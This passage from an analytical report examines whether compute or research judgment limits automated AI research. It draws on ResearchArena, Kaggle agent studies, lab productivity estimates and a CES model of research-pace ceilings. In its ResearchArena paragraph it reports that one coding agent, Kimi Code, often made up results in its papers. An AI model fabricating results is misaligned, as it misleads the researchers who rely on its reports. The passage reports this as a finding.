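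This evidence does concern confirmation, but it comes from a contest where confirming a gain takes very little compute and the gain has to work at only one small size. In the simple formula, c is so small that the supply of good ideas limits progress. In the same contest, METR's agents used most of their budget on experiments, because they ran many more than experts do and chose them less well. So an automated researcher with poor judgment can run short of compute on a problem where an expert doesn't.

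Zhang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with ResearchArena, where better processors did not improve Codex's papers. They also compared the agents' papers, which cost about $9 each, with papers from FARS, an automated system built by the company Analemma, which cost about $1,040 each. The AI reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.06, below Claude Code's average.

Because that reviewer was unreliable, the comparison is weak evidence about quality. ResearchArena also measured whether agents could make good use of the compute they had, not whether a training method would work in a larger model. The agents often used their compute poorly. Kimi Code, the agent that most often made up results, spent about 4 hours on a paper, a third of the time Claude Code spent.

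In the Kaggle competitions, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that agents that use compute well can benefit from more of it. The extra compute went to a longer search as well as to scoring, and no solution had to work at a larger scale than the one at which the agents tested it.

### Laboratories' figures from 2026

METR has summarized several measures, its own and Anthropic's, of how much AI speeds up research. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reports that staff estimated their productivity gain at around 4x. METR's own survey found around 2x. Both reports advise great caution about these self-assessments. Anthropic also says that Mythos increased the amount of code the company merged into its software eightfold, but METR notes that code is hard to translate into research productivity. None of these figures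 measures how many improvements held up when checked.

OpenAI's record number of experiments per experimenter in August 2026 comes closer, since laboratories use experiments to confirm gains. But a higher count doesn't measure how many experiments were trustworthy or how many gains held up at a larger size.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found no sign that experiment compute would soon slow progress. This finding covers all uses of experiment compute, including confirmation.

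Productivity gains of this size are too small to show whether there is a ceiling. If research labor really had become four times as productive and compute had stayed the same, the CES function with equal weights would give a pace of 1.8x with ρ at −0.4, 1.9x at −0.2 and 2x at 0. A ρ of −0.4 implies a ceiling of 6x and a ρ of 0 implies none, but the paces they give differ by only about a tenth, far less than the uncertainty in staff members' estimates of their own productivity. With 1,000 times the labor, the same three values of ρ would give 4.9x, 10x and 32x.
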